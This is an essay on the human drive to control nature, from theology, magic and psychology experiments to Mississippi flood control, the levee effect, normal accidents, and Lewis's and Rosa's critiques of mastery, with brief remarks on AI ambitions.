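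Marres gives two practical reasons. Companies that want a lot of capital have to promise a lot, and governments have been reluctant to regulate them. But she doesn't think money and politics explain why so many people accept the ambition. To explain that, she turns to essays Blumenberg wrote in the 1940s and 1950s, when he was trying to understand the atomic bomb. He traced the belief that people may remake nature back through Bacon to medieval ideas about God's creation of the world. Marres uses this argument against Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) treats AI as a quest that defies God. She admires him for speaking out but thinks he is criticising an offshoot of his own tradition.

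Marres mentions that Peter Thiel and other founders talk about the Antichrist, and that advertisements for AI use the image of God creating Adam. This shows that they find Christian images useful, but not that Christian belief motivates them, since advertisers also use images of love to sell cars. Her financial explanation is easier to test. If it is right, the promises should shrink when investors become cautious, whereas a centuries-old belief should persist.

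Blumenberg's later book also makes it hard to cite him in support of the claim that modern ambitions derive from Christian ideas. By 1966 he was saying that the modern age opposes what came before it more than it draws on it.

China is a problem for all the Christian explanations. Its government seeds clouds over large parts of the country to make rain, and its companies are racing to build the same kinds of AI as American companies. Grant has a good reply. He says that Asians could resist the dominating Europeans only by accepting the forms that threatened them. Theology could then have helped to start the project, and competition could have spread it. But if competition is enough to explain why Chinese founders build AI, it may also be enough to explain why Californian founders do.

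### Magic at sea and on land

In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), the American philosopher John Dewey starts from a need much older than Christianity, the need for security in a dangerous world. He says that people have sought it in two ways. They have prayed, sacrificed and performed rituals to win over the powers that decide their fate, but this mainly changes how they feel about the world. They have also invented arts, such as building and weaving, that change the world itself by turning natural forces to human use.

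Dewey thought Plato and Aristotle ranked the crafts below the contemplation of unchanging things because practical action is uncertain. Every practical situation is slightly different from the last, so someone who acts can never be completely sure of the result. On this reading, the Greek philosophers wanted to escape contingency as much as any modern engineer does, but they tried to do it by thinking. Dewey defended the pursuit of control, but he advised people to give up the search for certainty and settle for the greater, though always imperfect, security that science and technology can provide.

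The Polish anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who lived in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea during the First World War, found people there using both of Dewey's methods. In the calm inner lagoon, villagers caught fish by poisoning the water, a safe and reliable method, and used no magic. For fishing on the open sea, where men could drown or come home with nothing, they performed long rituals. Malinowski concluded that people turn to magic when their skill is not enough. He noted that the islanders did not confuse magic with practical skill, since no gardener tried to mend a broken fence with a spell.

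His fellow anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown suggested in 1939 that a ritual may produce some of the fear it relieves, because someone who believes the ritual is necessary will be anxious if he can't perform it. Still, *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) lists similar cases from elsewhere. Baseball players whose positions depend more on luck have more rituals, and pitchers are especially likely to think that a certain shirt helps them win.

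People in England gave up magic before they had anything better, the British historian Keith Thomas concluded in *Religion and the Decline of Magic* (1971). This is not the order we would expect if magic fills the gap that technology leaves, since it should then decline as technology improves. In the sixteenth century, people went to local wizards, known as cunning folk, to treat illness or find stolen goods. By the end of the seventeenth century, most educated people had stopped doing this, though doctors still could not cure plague or smallpox and fire insurance had only just begun. Thomas thought people had come to expect that human effort would eventually find solutions. Religion also played a part, because Protestant preachers attacked both the cunning folk and the holy water and saints of the Catholic Church, which left people with prayer and their own efforts.

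Later research makes this history less of a problem for Malinowski's theory. The historian Owen Davies has shown that ordinary people kept consulting cunning folk into the nineteenth century and later. The poor had the least protection against misfortune, so they may have kept their magic because they still needed it. But this doesn't explain the educated minority, who took up Bacon's programme even though their children also died of smallpox. They seem to have had confidence in the programme before it produced results.

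### Experiments on losing control

Psychologists have tried to produce the effect in the laboratory. According to *compensatory control theory*, people dislike feeling that they lack control over their lives and compensate by seeing order elsewhere, for example in a God, a government or a pattern. The six experiments that Whitson and Galinsky reported in 2008 did much to popularize the idea. In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The values are approximate and derived from the published test statistics.

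| People | How the experimenters lowered control | What these participants did | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Gave random feedback on a puzzle | Expressed a greater need for structure | 0.8 |
| 36 | Gave random feedback on a puzzle | Saw objects in 5.2 of 12 empty pictures, against 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 41 | Asked them to recall an event they did not control | Saw more connection between a superstitious act and later success | 0.6 |
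| 25 | Asked them to recall a threat they did not control | Saw images in 2.9 of 10 patterns of random dots, against 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 44 | Told them that the stock market was volatile | Remembered 5.0 bad reports about a company that had 4, against 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 50 | Asked them to recall an event they did not control | Saw objects in 5.4 of the empty pictures, against about 3.4 | 0.7 |

In the last experiment, some participants who had recalled an uncontrollable event then filled in a questionnaire about a value that mattered to them. They saw no more objects than people who had recalled nothing. This suggests that a bad feeling caused the effect and that participants could relieve that feeling in other ways.

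Whitson and Galinsky admit that their samples were small, but argue that only large effects could have reached significance with so few people and that the results all agree. That agreement is a reason for suspicion. If the true effect were 0.7, each experiment would reach significance only about half the time with samples of these sizes. The experiment with 36 people just missed significance, and the chance that the other five would all reach it is only about 1 in 25. Researchers who run many small studies and publish the ones that work can easily get a record like this without any dishonesty.

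The best-known study of control and religion was smaller still. In 2008, Aaron Kay and colleagues asked people to describe a pleasant recent event that they had either controlled completely or not controlled at all. Those who described an event they hadn't controlled then expressed more belief in a God who controls events, though not in a God who merely created the world. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues point out in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2018) that the original groups had nine people each. A study that small would have had at most a 17% chance of detecting an effect of average size for this field.

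Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment with 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States, after registering their methods and analysis in advance. On a seven-point scale, Dutch participants who recalled an uncontrollable event scored 2.55 for belief in a controlling God, compared with 2.76 for the others. For Americans, the scores were 3.37 and 3.20. After adjusting for how religious participants were, the Dutch results were about 5 times more likely, and the American results 11 times more likely, if recalling an uncontrollable event had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

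The participants followed the instructions and described events they had or had not controlled, but this made no measurable difference to how much control they felt they had over their lives in general. One man wrote about a neighbour who had secretly paid for dinner, a pleasant surprise that was unlikely to turn anyone to religion. The replication is therefore strong evidence against the experimental method but weaker evidence against the theory, because it never produced the loss of control whose effects it was meant to measure.

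Other attempts had similar results. *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reported seven experiments and found no effect of manipulating control on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or the tendency to detect living agents. It also reanalysed the main evidence for an effect, *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (Landau, Kay and Whitson, 2015), which had combined 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.25 between lowered control and a preference for order. Allowing for unpublished failures reduced the correlation to about 0.19, or a *d* of just under 0.4. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) combined published and unpublished studies and found an average effect close to zero (*d* = −0.05).

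People's ordinary feelings fit the theory better. Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God (a rank correlation of −0.14), though Hoogeveen and colleagues found no such link among the Dutch. The researchers suggest that the Dutch may rely on their government or on science instead. The American correlation could also arise because people who believe God runs everything may conclude that they have less control over their own lives.

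Even a successful experiment of this kind would be odd evidence for a drive to mastery, because a person who feels helpless and turns to God or the government is accepting that someone else is in charge. A 2010 study by the Dutch psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens and his colleagues is more relevant. They reported that people who had been made to feel a lack of control believed more strongly in human progress. If so, belief in progress can provide some of the comfort that belief in providence used to, as Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation would suggest. But this finding needs a large replication, given how similar studies have fared. And someone who is sure that progress will happen may feel less need to work for it.

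### A motive and a direction

Even if psychologists eventually show that people who lose control want it back, that would not explain why modern technology developed when and where it did. People in tenth-century France or ancient Egypt lost control of their lives at least as often. If insecurity drove technological development, the most insecure societies should have advanced furthest. But in the seventeenth century, war, hunger and disease killed perhaps a quarter of the people in the German lands, while the Dutch Republic, probably the richest country in Europe, drained lakes, ground lenses and sold insurance. Fear may give people a reason to want control, but to pursue it they also need money, skills and some expectation of success.

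The theologians and their readers could have supplied that expectation in Europe, and this is the most plausible role for religion in this history. Weber and Grant both describe people who began something for God and descendants who continued it for other reasons. An explanation of how the project began therefore need not describe what people working on it now believe or feel.

Institutions can also require people to exert control when they have no strong desire for it. Along the North Sea coast, landowners had to maintain their own stretch of the dike, since one weak section could let the sea flood everybody. Under the old dike laws, a man who could no longer do the work stuck his spade in the dike and left, and whoever pulled it out took over his land and his share of the repairs.

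## How control of nature creates new hazards

French settlers on the Mississippi began with much the same arrangement as landowners on the North Sea coast. A 1724 law ordered homeowners along the river at New Orleans to raise the bank in front of their houses. McPhee (1987), in *Atchafalaya*, thinks it worked about as well as rules requiring householders to shovel snow. The first levees, or dikes, were three feet high and full of defects. They held partly because the opposite bank had none, so high water could spread over the land there. In 1727 the governor declared the city's levee complete and promised that the settlement would soon be floodproof. New Orleans flooded in 1735 and 1785.

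Over the next century, the levees made the river more dangerous. This is an example of a *manufactured risk*, a hazard that comes from the technology or institution meant to make life safer or more predictable. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens popularized the term in the 1990s. Control can create such hazards in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Raising the river

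By 1828 the levees of southern Louisiana formed a continuous wall. Water that used to spread over the swamps now stayed in the channel, so the river rose and people built the levees higher. In 1850 Congress gave the states millions of acres of swamp, which they could sell to pay for more levees. The buyers drained much of the land for farming and then demanded protection for it. But the swamps had held floodwater and released it slowly, so draining them made the floods worse. According to McPhee, the river ran higher in the 1870s than ever before, and it did more damage wherever a levee broke.

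Congress created the Mississippi River Commission in 1879 and ordered it to prevent destructive floods. The Army Corps of Engineers, which controlled the commission, relied on levees alone because it expected a confined river to deepen its own bed. James Eads, an engineer on the commission, had already used a pair of jetties to make the river do this at its mouth. He said that fixed laws govern every atom in the river, so an engineer who ignores none of them can be certain of his results. Bacon had also said that people command nature by obeying it, but he never claimed to know all of nature's laws.

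In 1927, after months of rain, the Mississippi broke through its levees in more than a hundred places. It covered about 70,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland, and drove more than 600,000 people from their homes. To save New Orleans, the authorities dynamited a levee below the city and flooded two poorer parishes. Levees upstream soon broke, so the explosion was probably unnecessary. The next year Congress stopped relying on levees alone and paid for spillways and floodways, which let engineers release water deliberately.

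### Old River

Above Baton Rouge, the Mississippi comes close to a smaller river, the Atchafalaya. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Old River Control* (2009), the Atchafalaya route to the Gulf of Mexico is 142 miles long, compared with 315 miles by the main channel. Rivers that build deltas grow longer and silt up until they spill over into a shorter route, and the Mississippi has done this about once every thousand years.

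People hastened the Mississippi's next change of course. In 1831 the steamboat captain Henry Shreve dug through the neck of a bend in the river to shorten the trip for boats. Part of the old bend, later called Old River, still connected the Mississippi to the Atchafalaya. In 1839 Louisiana began to clear a thirty-mile log jam from the head of the Atchafalaya. The unblocked Atchafalaya cut a deeper bed, which drew in more water, which cut the bed deeper still. Its share of the combined flow of the Mississippi and the Red River rose from less than 10% in 1850 to 13% in 1900 and 30% in 1950.

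If the Atchafalaya took the rest of the Mississippi's flow, New Orleans would lose its drinking water, and the refineries and chemical plants upstream would lose the fresh water they need. But the Corps could not close off the Atchafalaya, because it carried floodwater away from New Orleans and supplied towns, farms and fisheries along its course. In 1954 Congress authorised works to keep the division of water between the two rivers as it had been in 1950. The Corps dammed Old River and dug a new channel, with a gated concrete structure called the Low Sill to regulate the flow.

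The Low Sill opened in the early 1960s, and no great flood tested it for ten years. The Corps declared victory over the river: "We harnessed it, straightened it, regularized it, shackled it." During those years, sediment settled in the main channel, so the next flood would run higher.

During the flood in the spring of 1973, Raphael Kazmann, an engineer at Louisiana State University, walked onto the Low Sill, felt it shake like a station platform when a loaded freight train passes, and went straight back to his car. LeRoy Dugas, who ran the gates, told McPhee that the vibration would close an open car door. The operators had to leave all eleven gates open to reduce the force on the structure, but the water rushing through was digging away the ground underneath. A concrete wall 67 feet high fell into the river. The flood exposed about 50 feet of the 90-foot steel piles that held the structure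 up. Engineers later drilled down through the concrete, lowered a television camera, and saw fish in the hole that the water had dug under the structure.

The Low Sill survived, but with permanent damage. Its design allowed for a 37-foot difference in water level between the two rivers, but after 1973 engineers considered only 22 feet safe. The Atchafalaya took almost 35% of the flow until 1975, and the Corps did not get its share back to 30% until 1977. The Corps then built a second structure for $206 million, about three times the cost of the original works, not adjusted for inflation.

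In *If the Old River Control Structure Fails?*, Kazmann and Johnson (1980) estimated that weather like that of 1973 occurs about once in 25 years, and that a failure would cost between $1.6 billion and $4.0 billion. They thought the Atchafalaya was certain to capture the Mississippi's main flow, perhaps the next year, perhaps in thirty or forty years. Forty years later, the Mississippi has kept its course, despite a flood in 2011 that was larger than the one in 1973. Kazmann and Johnson were wrong about the timing, partly because the Corps finished the second structure, as they had urged.

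But the Corps can never finish the job. Sediment is piling up on the riverbed and making water back up during floods, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The Advocate (2023) described a $34.2 million contract to block off the Low Sill so engineers could drain and inspect it for the first time since 1987.

The works keep the Mississippi from shifting to the Atchafalaya, but the Atchafalaya is still the steeper route, so the cause of the shift remains. The hazard is partly natural, because without human interference the river would probably have moved by now or would do so before long. People sped up the process, and they built cities and factories that cannot move with the river.

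### The levee effect

In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the American geographer Gilbert White described how a levee can make a large flood more destructive even if the river doesn't change. The levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build on the land behind it. A flood big enough to overtop the levee then destroys more than it would have before. Geographers call this the *levee effect*.

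Suppose 100 houses stand on a flood plain, and a flood does 50,000 of damage to each once every ten years on average. The average loss is 500,000 a year. A levee is then built that stops every flood except one that comes once a century. If no more houses are built, the average loss falls to 50,000 a year. If the number grows to 300, the average loss is 150,000 a year, less than a third of the original figure, but the rare flood now costs 15 million instead of 5 million.

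The average yearly loss from floods is *p* × *N* × *d*, where *p* is the yearly chance of a flood, *N* the number of houses and *d* the damage to each. A levee that makes floods ten times rarer reduces this average as long as *N* × *d* grows less than tenfold, but the loss in a single flood rises if *N* × *d* grows at all. Critics can therefore be right that a levee makes the worst flood more damaging, while its defenders are right that it reduces the average loss.

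In the recent study *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues tested whether levees attract building. They used a national database of American levees and about seventy years of yearly land-use maps to compare urban growth before and after each levee was built. Growth on the protected flood plains sped up by 62%, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. The county comparison allows for places that were growing faster anyway, but it doesn't rule out that a town may build a levee where it already plans to expand. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared changes in places that got a levee with changes in places that did not, and found that new levees increased the rate of house-building by more than 50%.

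Neither result is near the tenfold growth in the example, but both studies measured building rather than flood losses. Ding and colleagues also found that the effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they attribute to laws that restrict building on flood plains. Such laws can also create a levee effect. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that development clusters within 250 metres of the official boundary, although floods can extend beyond it.

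Evidence about deaths is weaker. In Bangladesh's 2017 flood, 3 people per 100,000 died in a rural area behind an embankment, compared with 1 per 100,000 in an unprotected area across the river. In *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020) suggest that people behind embankments prepare less for floods, but they advise caution. The two areas had about 111,000 and 146,000 inhabitants, so the rates represent roughly three deaths and one or two deaths, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

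Levees also reduce flood losses, as intended. In *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation*, Cano-Pecharroman and Hahn (2026) estimated the effect of ten kinds of flood protection in American metropolitan areas. Levees saved the most, up to $20,000 per insurance policyholder, though personal advice to householders on protecting their homes saved nearly as much. These per-policyholder savings leave out the levee effect because they do not count the extra policyholders who moved in.

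Levees can also endanger people who live far from them. *Flood teleconnections from levees undermine disaster resilience* describes how inland levees change distant water levels and can increase the danger to communities without protection. This hazard can arise even when the people behind the levee are safe, unlike the levee effect, in which the protected people are themselves at risk.

Nicholas Pinter, a flood researcher interviewed by UC Davis, says levees make sense if the people and buildings they protect are concentrated, valuable and already there. The last condition is aimed at the levee effect and would rule out a levee on empty land that developers hope to fill, such as the one at Natomas, near Sacramento.

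### Forests in straight rows

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott describes how foresters in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony tried to make the supply of timber predictable. They worked out how much wood a standard tree contains at each age, cleared old mixed forests and planted rows of spruce or pine that were all the same age. The first crop did very well because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. The second often grew badly, and Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30%. By clearing away dead wood and undergrowth, the foresters had also removed insects, birds and fungi that kept the forest healthy. Later foresters tried to make up for the loss by putting up nesting boxes and bringing in ants.

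The foresters mistakenly removed things they needed but did not measure. A spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so they never saw the result.

The record of German forestry is more mixed than Scott suggests. Planted conifers supplied German industry for two centuries, and the forest scientist Hans Pretzsch and his colleagues reported in 2014 that Central European spruces were growing about a third faster than in 1960. But after 2018, drought and bark beetles destroyed roughly half a million hectares of German forest, much of it spruce. Uniform forests can produce a lot of wood for a long time, but because their trees are vulnerable to the same threats, many can die at once.

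### Normal accidents

Scott's foresters and the Corps both faced slow processes, but the American sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents that take minutes. He wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after examining the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. They also concluded from another instrument that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped.

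Perrow thought accidents like this were inevitable in systems with two properties. One is *complex interaction*, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to think. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, since students can wait a week if a lecturer falls ill. An assembly line can be tightly coupled, but its interactions are simple enough that everyone can see where it has stopped. Perrow used "normal" to mean that small faults will sooner or later combine in a system with both properties, however careful its operators are, not that accidents are frequent.

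Safety devices can make matters worse, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, metal plates that engineers had added for safety to the Fermi reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. At Old River in 1973, a single process, erosion, damaged the structure, so it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

Commercial flying is a problem for Perrow's theory. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, yet the American statistician Arnold Barnett has calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Rare accidents still happen, as the theory predicts, but it is a weak theory if it rules out only perfect safety. It would be better with a condition about whether people can learn from accidents. Airlines have had many crashes, each terrible but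 limited, and investigators have used them to correct later designs. A reactor meltdown can do so much damage that engineers cannot learn from hundreds of them in the same way.

### Who answers for the hazard

In *Risk Society* (1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that rich countries had begun to worry less about sharing out wealth and more about sharing out the dangers of producing it, such as radiation, toxic chemicals and pollution. People cannot see these hazards, so they have to rely on experts to detect them. The hazards cross borders, and so many people contribute to them that nobody is clearly responsible. They may also be too large to insure. In 1957 private insurers would cover an American reactor for only $60 million, so Congress added $500 million of public money and capped liability at the total.

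Beck's explanation of why modern hazards are hard to govern is stronger than his argument that they are new. Plague also crossed borders, and nobody could see it or insure against it. A nuclear accident differs from plague because someone could have decided not to build the reactor.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner asked why people keep systems that they know to be dangerous. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he described technological change as *drift*, rejecting the idea that machines have a will of their own. People adopt one innovation after another, each has unintended effects, and together they move society in a direction it never chose. He also described *reverse adaptation*, in which people change their ends to suit the means they have. For example, an agency that has built a large system will look for missions that use it.

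At Old River, Congress called the flow of 1950 "desirable", although it was just the river's flow when planning began. McPhee reports that crawfishermen later asked the Corps for more water and shrimpers for less. The political argument was lively, but it was about how to set the gates. Some 2.9 million people depended on the works, so hardly anyone could risk asking whether to have them.

Winner suggested temporarily taking some systems apart to find out which ones people need. Since 2006 the Dutch have tried something similar with their rivers. They have moved dikes inland and lowered flood plains at more than thirty places, which lets the water spread further while still keeping it under control.

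| Mechanism | How control creates the hazard | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back change | Works prevent a change while the pressure for it remains | Letting part of the change happen |
| Levee effect | Protection attracts people to a dangerous place | Keeping the protected land empty |
| Displacement | Protecting one place sends the harm to another | Giving the water somewhere harmless to go |
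| Simplification | Managers remove things they need but do not measure | Keeping some of the variety |
| Normal accident | Small faults combine faster than operators can understand them | Simpler connections, or more time to react |
| Reverse adaptation | People adjust their goals to a system and so keep it | Trying to do without it |

### What control has achieved

Two hundred years ago, more than four in ten children died before they were five, compared with about one in twenty-seven now. With today's number of births, about 50 million more children would die every year at the old rate. In the United States, infectious diseases killed 797 of every 100,000 people in 1900 and 36 in 1980, before AIDS pushed the rate up again. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century and has infected nobody naturally since 1977.

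Natural disasters have also become less deadly. They killed roughly half a million people a year in the 1920s and about 50,000 a year in the 2010s, when the world had almost four times as many people. A few catastrophes in China and the Soviet Union account for most of the early deaths, but the records missed many smaller disasters, so the true fall may be larger. Not all of the fall came from controlling nature. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, and one of similar strength killed about 3,400 there in 2007. Nobody could stop either storm, but by 2007 Bangladesh had warnings, shelters and volunteers who helped people reach them. The fellows of Salomon's House, in Bacon's *New Atlantis*, likewise warned people of storms and advised them what to do.

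No human-made accident so far has killed nearly as many people as these gains have saved. One of the worst happened in 1975, when the Banqiao dam in China, built to control floods, failed. Estimates of the deaths range from 26,000 to more than 200,000. Even the highest estimate is lower than the number of child deaths the world now avoids every two days.

Only some of the new hazards, such as floods behind levees and dam failures, are rarer but more extreme. Air crashes have become rarer without becoming much worse. Antibiotic resistance causes steady losses instead of sudden ones. The drugs kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Resistant infections directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019, far more than all that year's natural disasters combined.

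### Jonas on success

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-American philosopher Hans Jonas argued that Bacon's programme is in danger because it has succeeded. It has produced more goods and kept more people alive, and both results require still more power over nature. For example, roughly half the people now living eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, so farmers cannot stop using it, even though it pollutes rivers and coasts.

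Jonas distinguished three degrees of power. The first is people's power over nature. The second is what that power became when it grew beyond their ability to direct or stop it. The third, which he thought people now need, is a "power over power", the ability of a whole society to restrain its own use of technology. When forecasts disagree and humanity's survival may be at stake, he wanted people to give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

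One objection to Jonas's rule is that restraint can also kill people. A government that had banned synthetic fertiliser in 1920 because of a frightening forecast would have caused famines that nobody would have connected with the ban. Jonas can reply that he applied his rule only to threats to humanity as a whole, and that past death rates are poor evidence about such threats. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But if the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the world would still have a better than 40% chance of avoiding one for 81 years, so the record since 1945 cannot rule out a risk of that size.

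If such a war would kill 500 million people, a 1% chance each year averages 5 million deaths a year, about a tenth of the child deaths the world now avoids. If the war killed everyone, the average would be about 80 million, more than the child deaths avoided. Jonas would have rejected the comparison, since he thought nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, whatever the average. The comparison also assumes that having vaccines means having warheads, although a government can keep the vaccines and dismantle the warheads.

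## If control succeeded, who would hold it and what would be lost

A government that keeps its vaccines and dismantles its warheads still has to decide who gets the vaccines. The British writer C. S. Lewis thought "man's conquest of nature" always comes down to such decisions. He argued this in *The Abolition of Man*, lectures from 1943 that Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2015) has put online. In the last lecture, he recalls a man dying of tuberculosis who said that "Man has Nature whacked" and accepted that the winning side has casualties too. (British doctors published their trial of streptomycin, a drug for tuberculosis, five years after the lectures.) Lewis asks what would follow if the man were right, without belittling what medicine has done.

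### Power over whom

Lewis considers the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. He argues that an air passenger has no power of his own over the air, just as a man does not become strong by paying another to carry him. The owners, the sellers or the government can refuse to let him fly. Other people can also use these inventions against him, by dropping bombs from aeroplanes or broadcasting propaganda by radio. Lewis concludes that man's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

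From there his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People who benefit from a power over nature depend on others, who can withhold it or turn it on them.
2. Any lasting use of such power, above all in breeding and education, is also a power of earlier generations over later ones.
3. One generation will eventually learn to shape its descendants as it pleases, and it will have thrown off the traditions of its own ancestors.
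4. Within that generation, a small minority will do the shaping. Lewis calls them the Conditioners.
5. The Conditioners decide what later people will regard as good, so no idea of the good can guide their decision.

The Conditioners can then act only on impulse, and their impulses come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Lewis infers that when people finally conquer nature, they become subject to it through the moods of a few hundred rulers. If he is right, the effort to eliminate chance would leave people entirely dependent on chance for whether their rulers are kind.

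The first premise is true of only some powers. In one of her furious notes on the book, which Lewisiana reproduces, the novelist Ayn Rand cannot believe Lewis thinks that giving people knowledge means gaining power over them. She has a point about knowledge that anyone can use. Parents who have learned to treat a child's diarrhoea with water, sugar and salt don't need anyone's permission. The end of smallpox protects people who have never heard of the vaccine, though the American and Russian governments still keep samples of the virus. Lewis's claim that contraceptives subject possible future generations to the will of the living is weaker still, because someone who never exists is not subject to anybody.

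The second premise depends on how much later generations can undo. Lewis grants that each generation resists the power of its predecessors. Suppose each one revises a fraction *r* of what it inherits. After *n* generations, the share of the original design that remains is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Less than half remains after seven generations if *r* is 10%, and half remains after 69, or roughly two thousand years, if *r* is 1%. The third premise needs an *r* very close to zero. Lewis has reason to expect this, because planners who can shape everything else about their descendants can also shape the wish to revise. But no planners have managed it. Lewis credits the "beneficent obstinacy" of mothers, nurses and children with defeating earlier schemes of education. Soviet schools taught atheism for about seventy years, yet the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in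 1991 to 72% in 2008.

Societies can reverse a policy more easily than its victims can recover from it. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Legislators later repealed the laws, but most of the victims never had children.

Institutions can also spread power, which counts against the fourth premise. Lewis considers public ownership and a world state, and answers that these would still give majorities power over minorities and governments power over the people. This is true, but a majority that has to obey the courts and may lose the next election is very different from a few hundred people who answer to nobody. Advanced AI might make such institutions harder to maintain, but Lewis meant his argument to hold for any technology.

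I think the fifth premise is the weakest. People can learn where a value comes from without giving it up. A mother who reads that hormones strengthen her attachment to her baby doesn't become indifferent to the baby. If a drug could switch the attachment off, she would decide whether to take it by consulting her other values, or the attachment itself. Lewis accepts that ordinary people can criticise their morality from within in this way. The Conditioners would have no basis for choosing only if they set aside all their values at once, and Lewis doesn't show that knowing how to produce a conscience would make anyone do that.

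At the least, if a few people could shape everyone else, the whole future would depend on what those few happened to care about, and this one very large uncertainty would replace many small ones.

Lewis expected readers to dismiss him as an enemy of progress. He compares such readers to an Irishman who found that a new stove halved his fuel bill and concluded that two would heat his house without fuel. Lewis accepts that people may have gained more than they lost from every conquest of nature so far. He objects to the final step, in which they treat their own minds and values as raw material, so his argument gives little support to anyone who opposes dikes or vaccines.

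### Odysseus and his rowers

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers of the Frankfurt School, wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) in exile in California. They argue that people set out to master nature because they feared it, and became more estranged from things as they gained power over them. Their best-known illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He hears the song but cannot move, and the rowers hear nothing. In Horkheimer and Adorno's reading, Odysseus escapes nature's power only by commanding other people and suppressing his own desires.

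Lewis's Conditioners stand above the process they run, while Odysseus is in charge and tied up at the same time, which may make him a better picture of a modern company director. But the episode doesn't show that mastering nature leads people to dominate one another. Odysseus commanded his crew long before he met the Sirens, and rulers owned slaves long before modern science. Jürgen Habermas, Adorno's former assistant, also objected that if reason is only a tool of domination, readers have no grounds to trust the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*.

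William Leiss, who had studied with Marcuse, asked a more practical question in *The Domination of Nature* (1972): who is the master supposed to be? He thought it could not be humanity, because humanity does not act as one. States and companies compete, and each uses its command over nature to gain an advantage over the others. Leiss quotes Lewis on this with approval. But he wanted to keep the idea of mastery and apply it to people's relationship with nature, and above all to their own destructive desires. Somebody would still have to decide which desires are destructive, which raises Lewis's question about who decides again.

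In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) devotes a chapter to technology, dominance and the promises of AI. He criticises what his predecessor Francis called the *technocratic paradigm*. Word on Fire quotes his definition, "the tendency to let the logic of efficiency, control and profit alone" shape people's lives. Because of the word "alone", the criticism applies to a hospital that treats only profitable patients, but not to one that merely schedules its operations efficiently. The Pope also describes AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance, which is a milder complaint than the one Marres found in the encyclical, that AI defies God.

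Leo XIV also relies on *subsidiarity*, the Catholic principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. Subsidiarity offers a practical answer to Lewis's problem, since a few hundred people would struggle to seize power that thousands of families, towns and hospitals hold separately. But it works best for technologies that small bodies can afford, and a town that can run its own school can hardly train its own advanced AI. George Grant made much the same point about computers and large corporations.

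### Rosa and the snow

Hartmut Rosa's objection would apply even if everyone shared the power equally. He uses the German word *Unverfügbarkeit* for whatever people cannot produce or have at will. D'Ambrosio (2021) reports in *Control Everything* that Rosa and his translator tried "non-availability" and "non-engineerability" before settling on "uncontrollability".

Front Porch Republic's *Observing Limits to Re-enchant a Mute World* (2023) gives examples of Rosa's four kinds of control, and the last column of the table applies them to snow.

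| Making the world | Examples | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Telescopes, microscopes, data sets | Satellites follow the storm |
| Reachable | Transport and communications | A flight takes tourists to the mountains |
| Manageable | Maps, medicine, knowledge of causes | Ploughs clear the snow and snow cannons make more |
| Useful | Turning things into means to human ends | A resort sells ski passes |

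According to Rosa, people never finish this work because a modern society has to keep growing just to stay as it is. In *Hartmut Rosa*, Raud quotes him as saying that the threat of losing what they already have drives people more than the hope of a better life. They come to see the world as a series of "points of aggression", things to subdue, and the world then falls mute. Rosa calls the opposite *resonance*, in which something touches a person, she responds, and the encounter changes her in a way nobody could have planned. In the interview *Tuning Back to the World* (Rosa, Cosenza and Gifuni, 2026), Rosa describes eagerly looking forward to a Pink Floyd concert that then did nothing for him, which he says happened twice.

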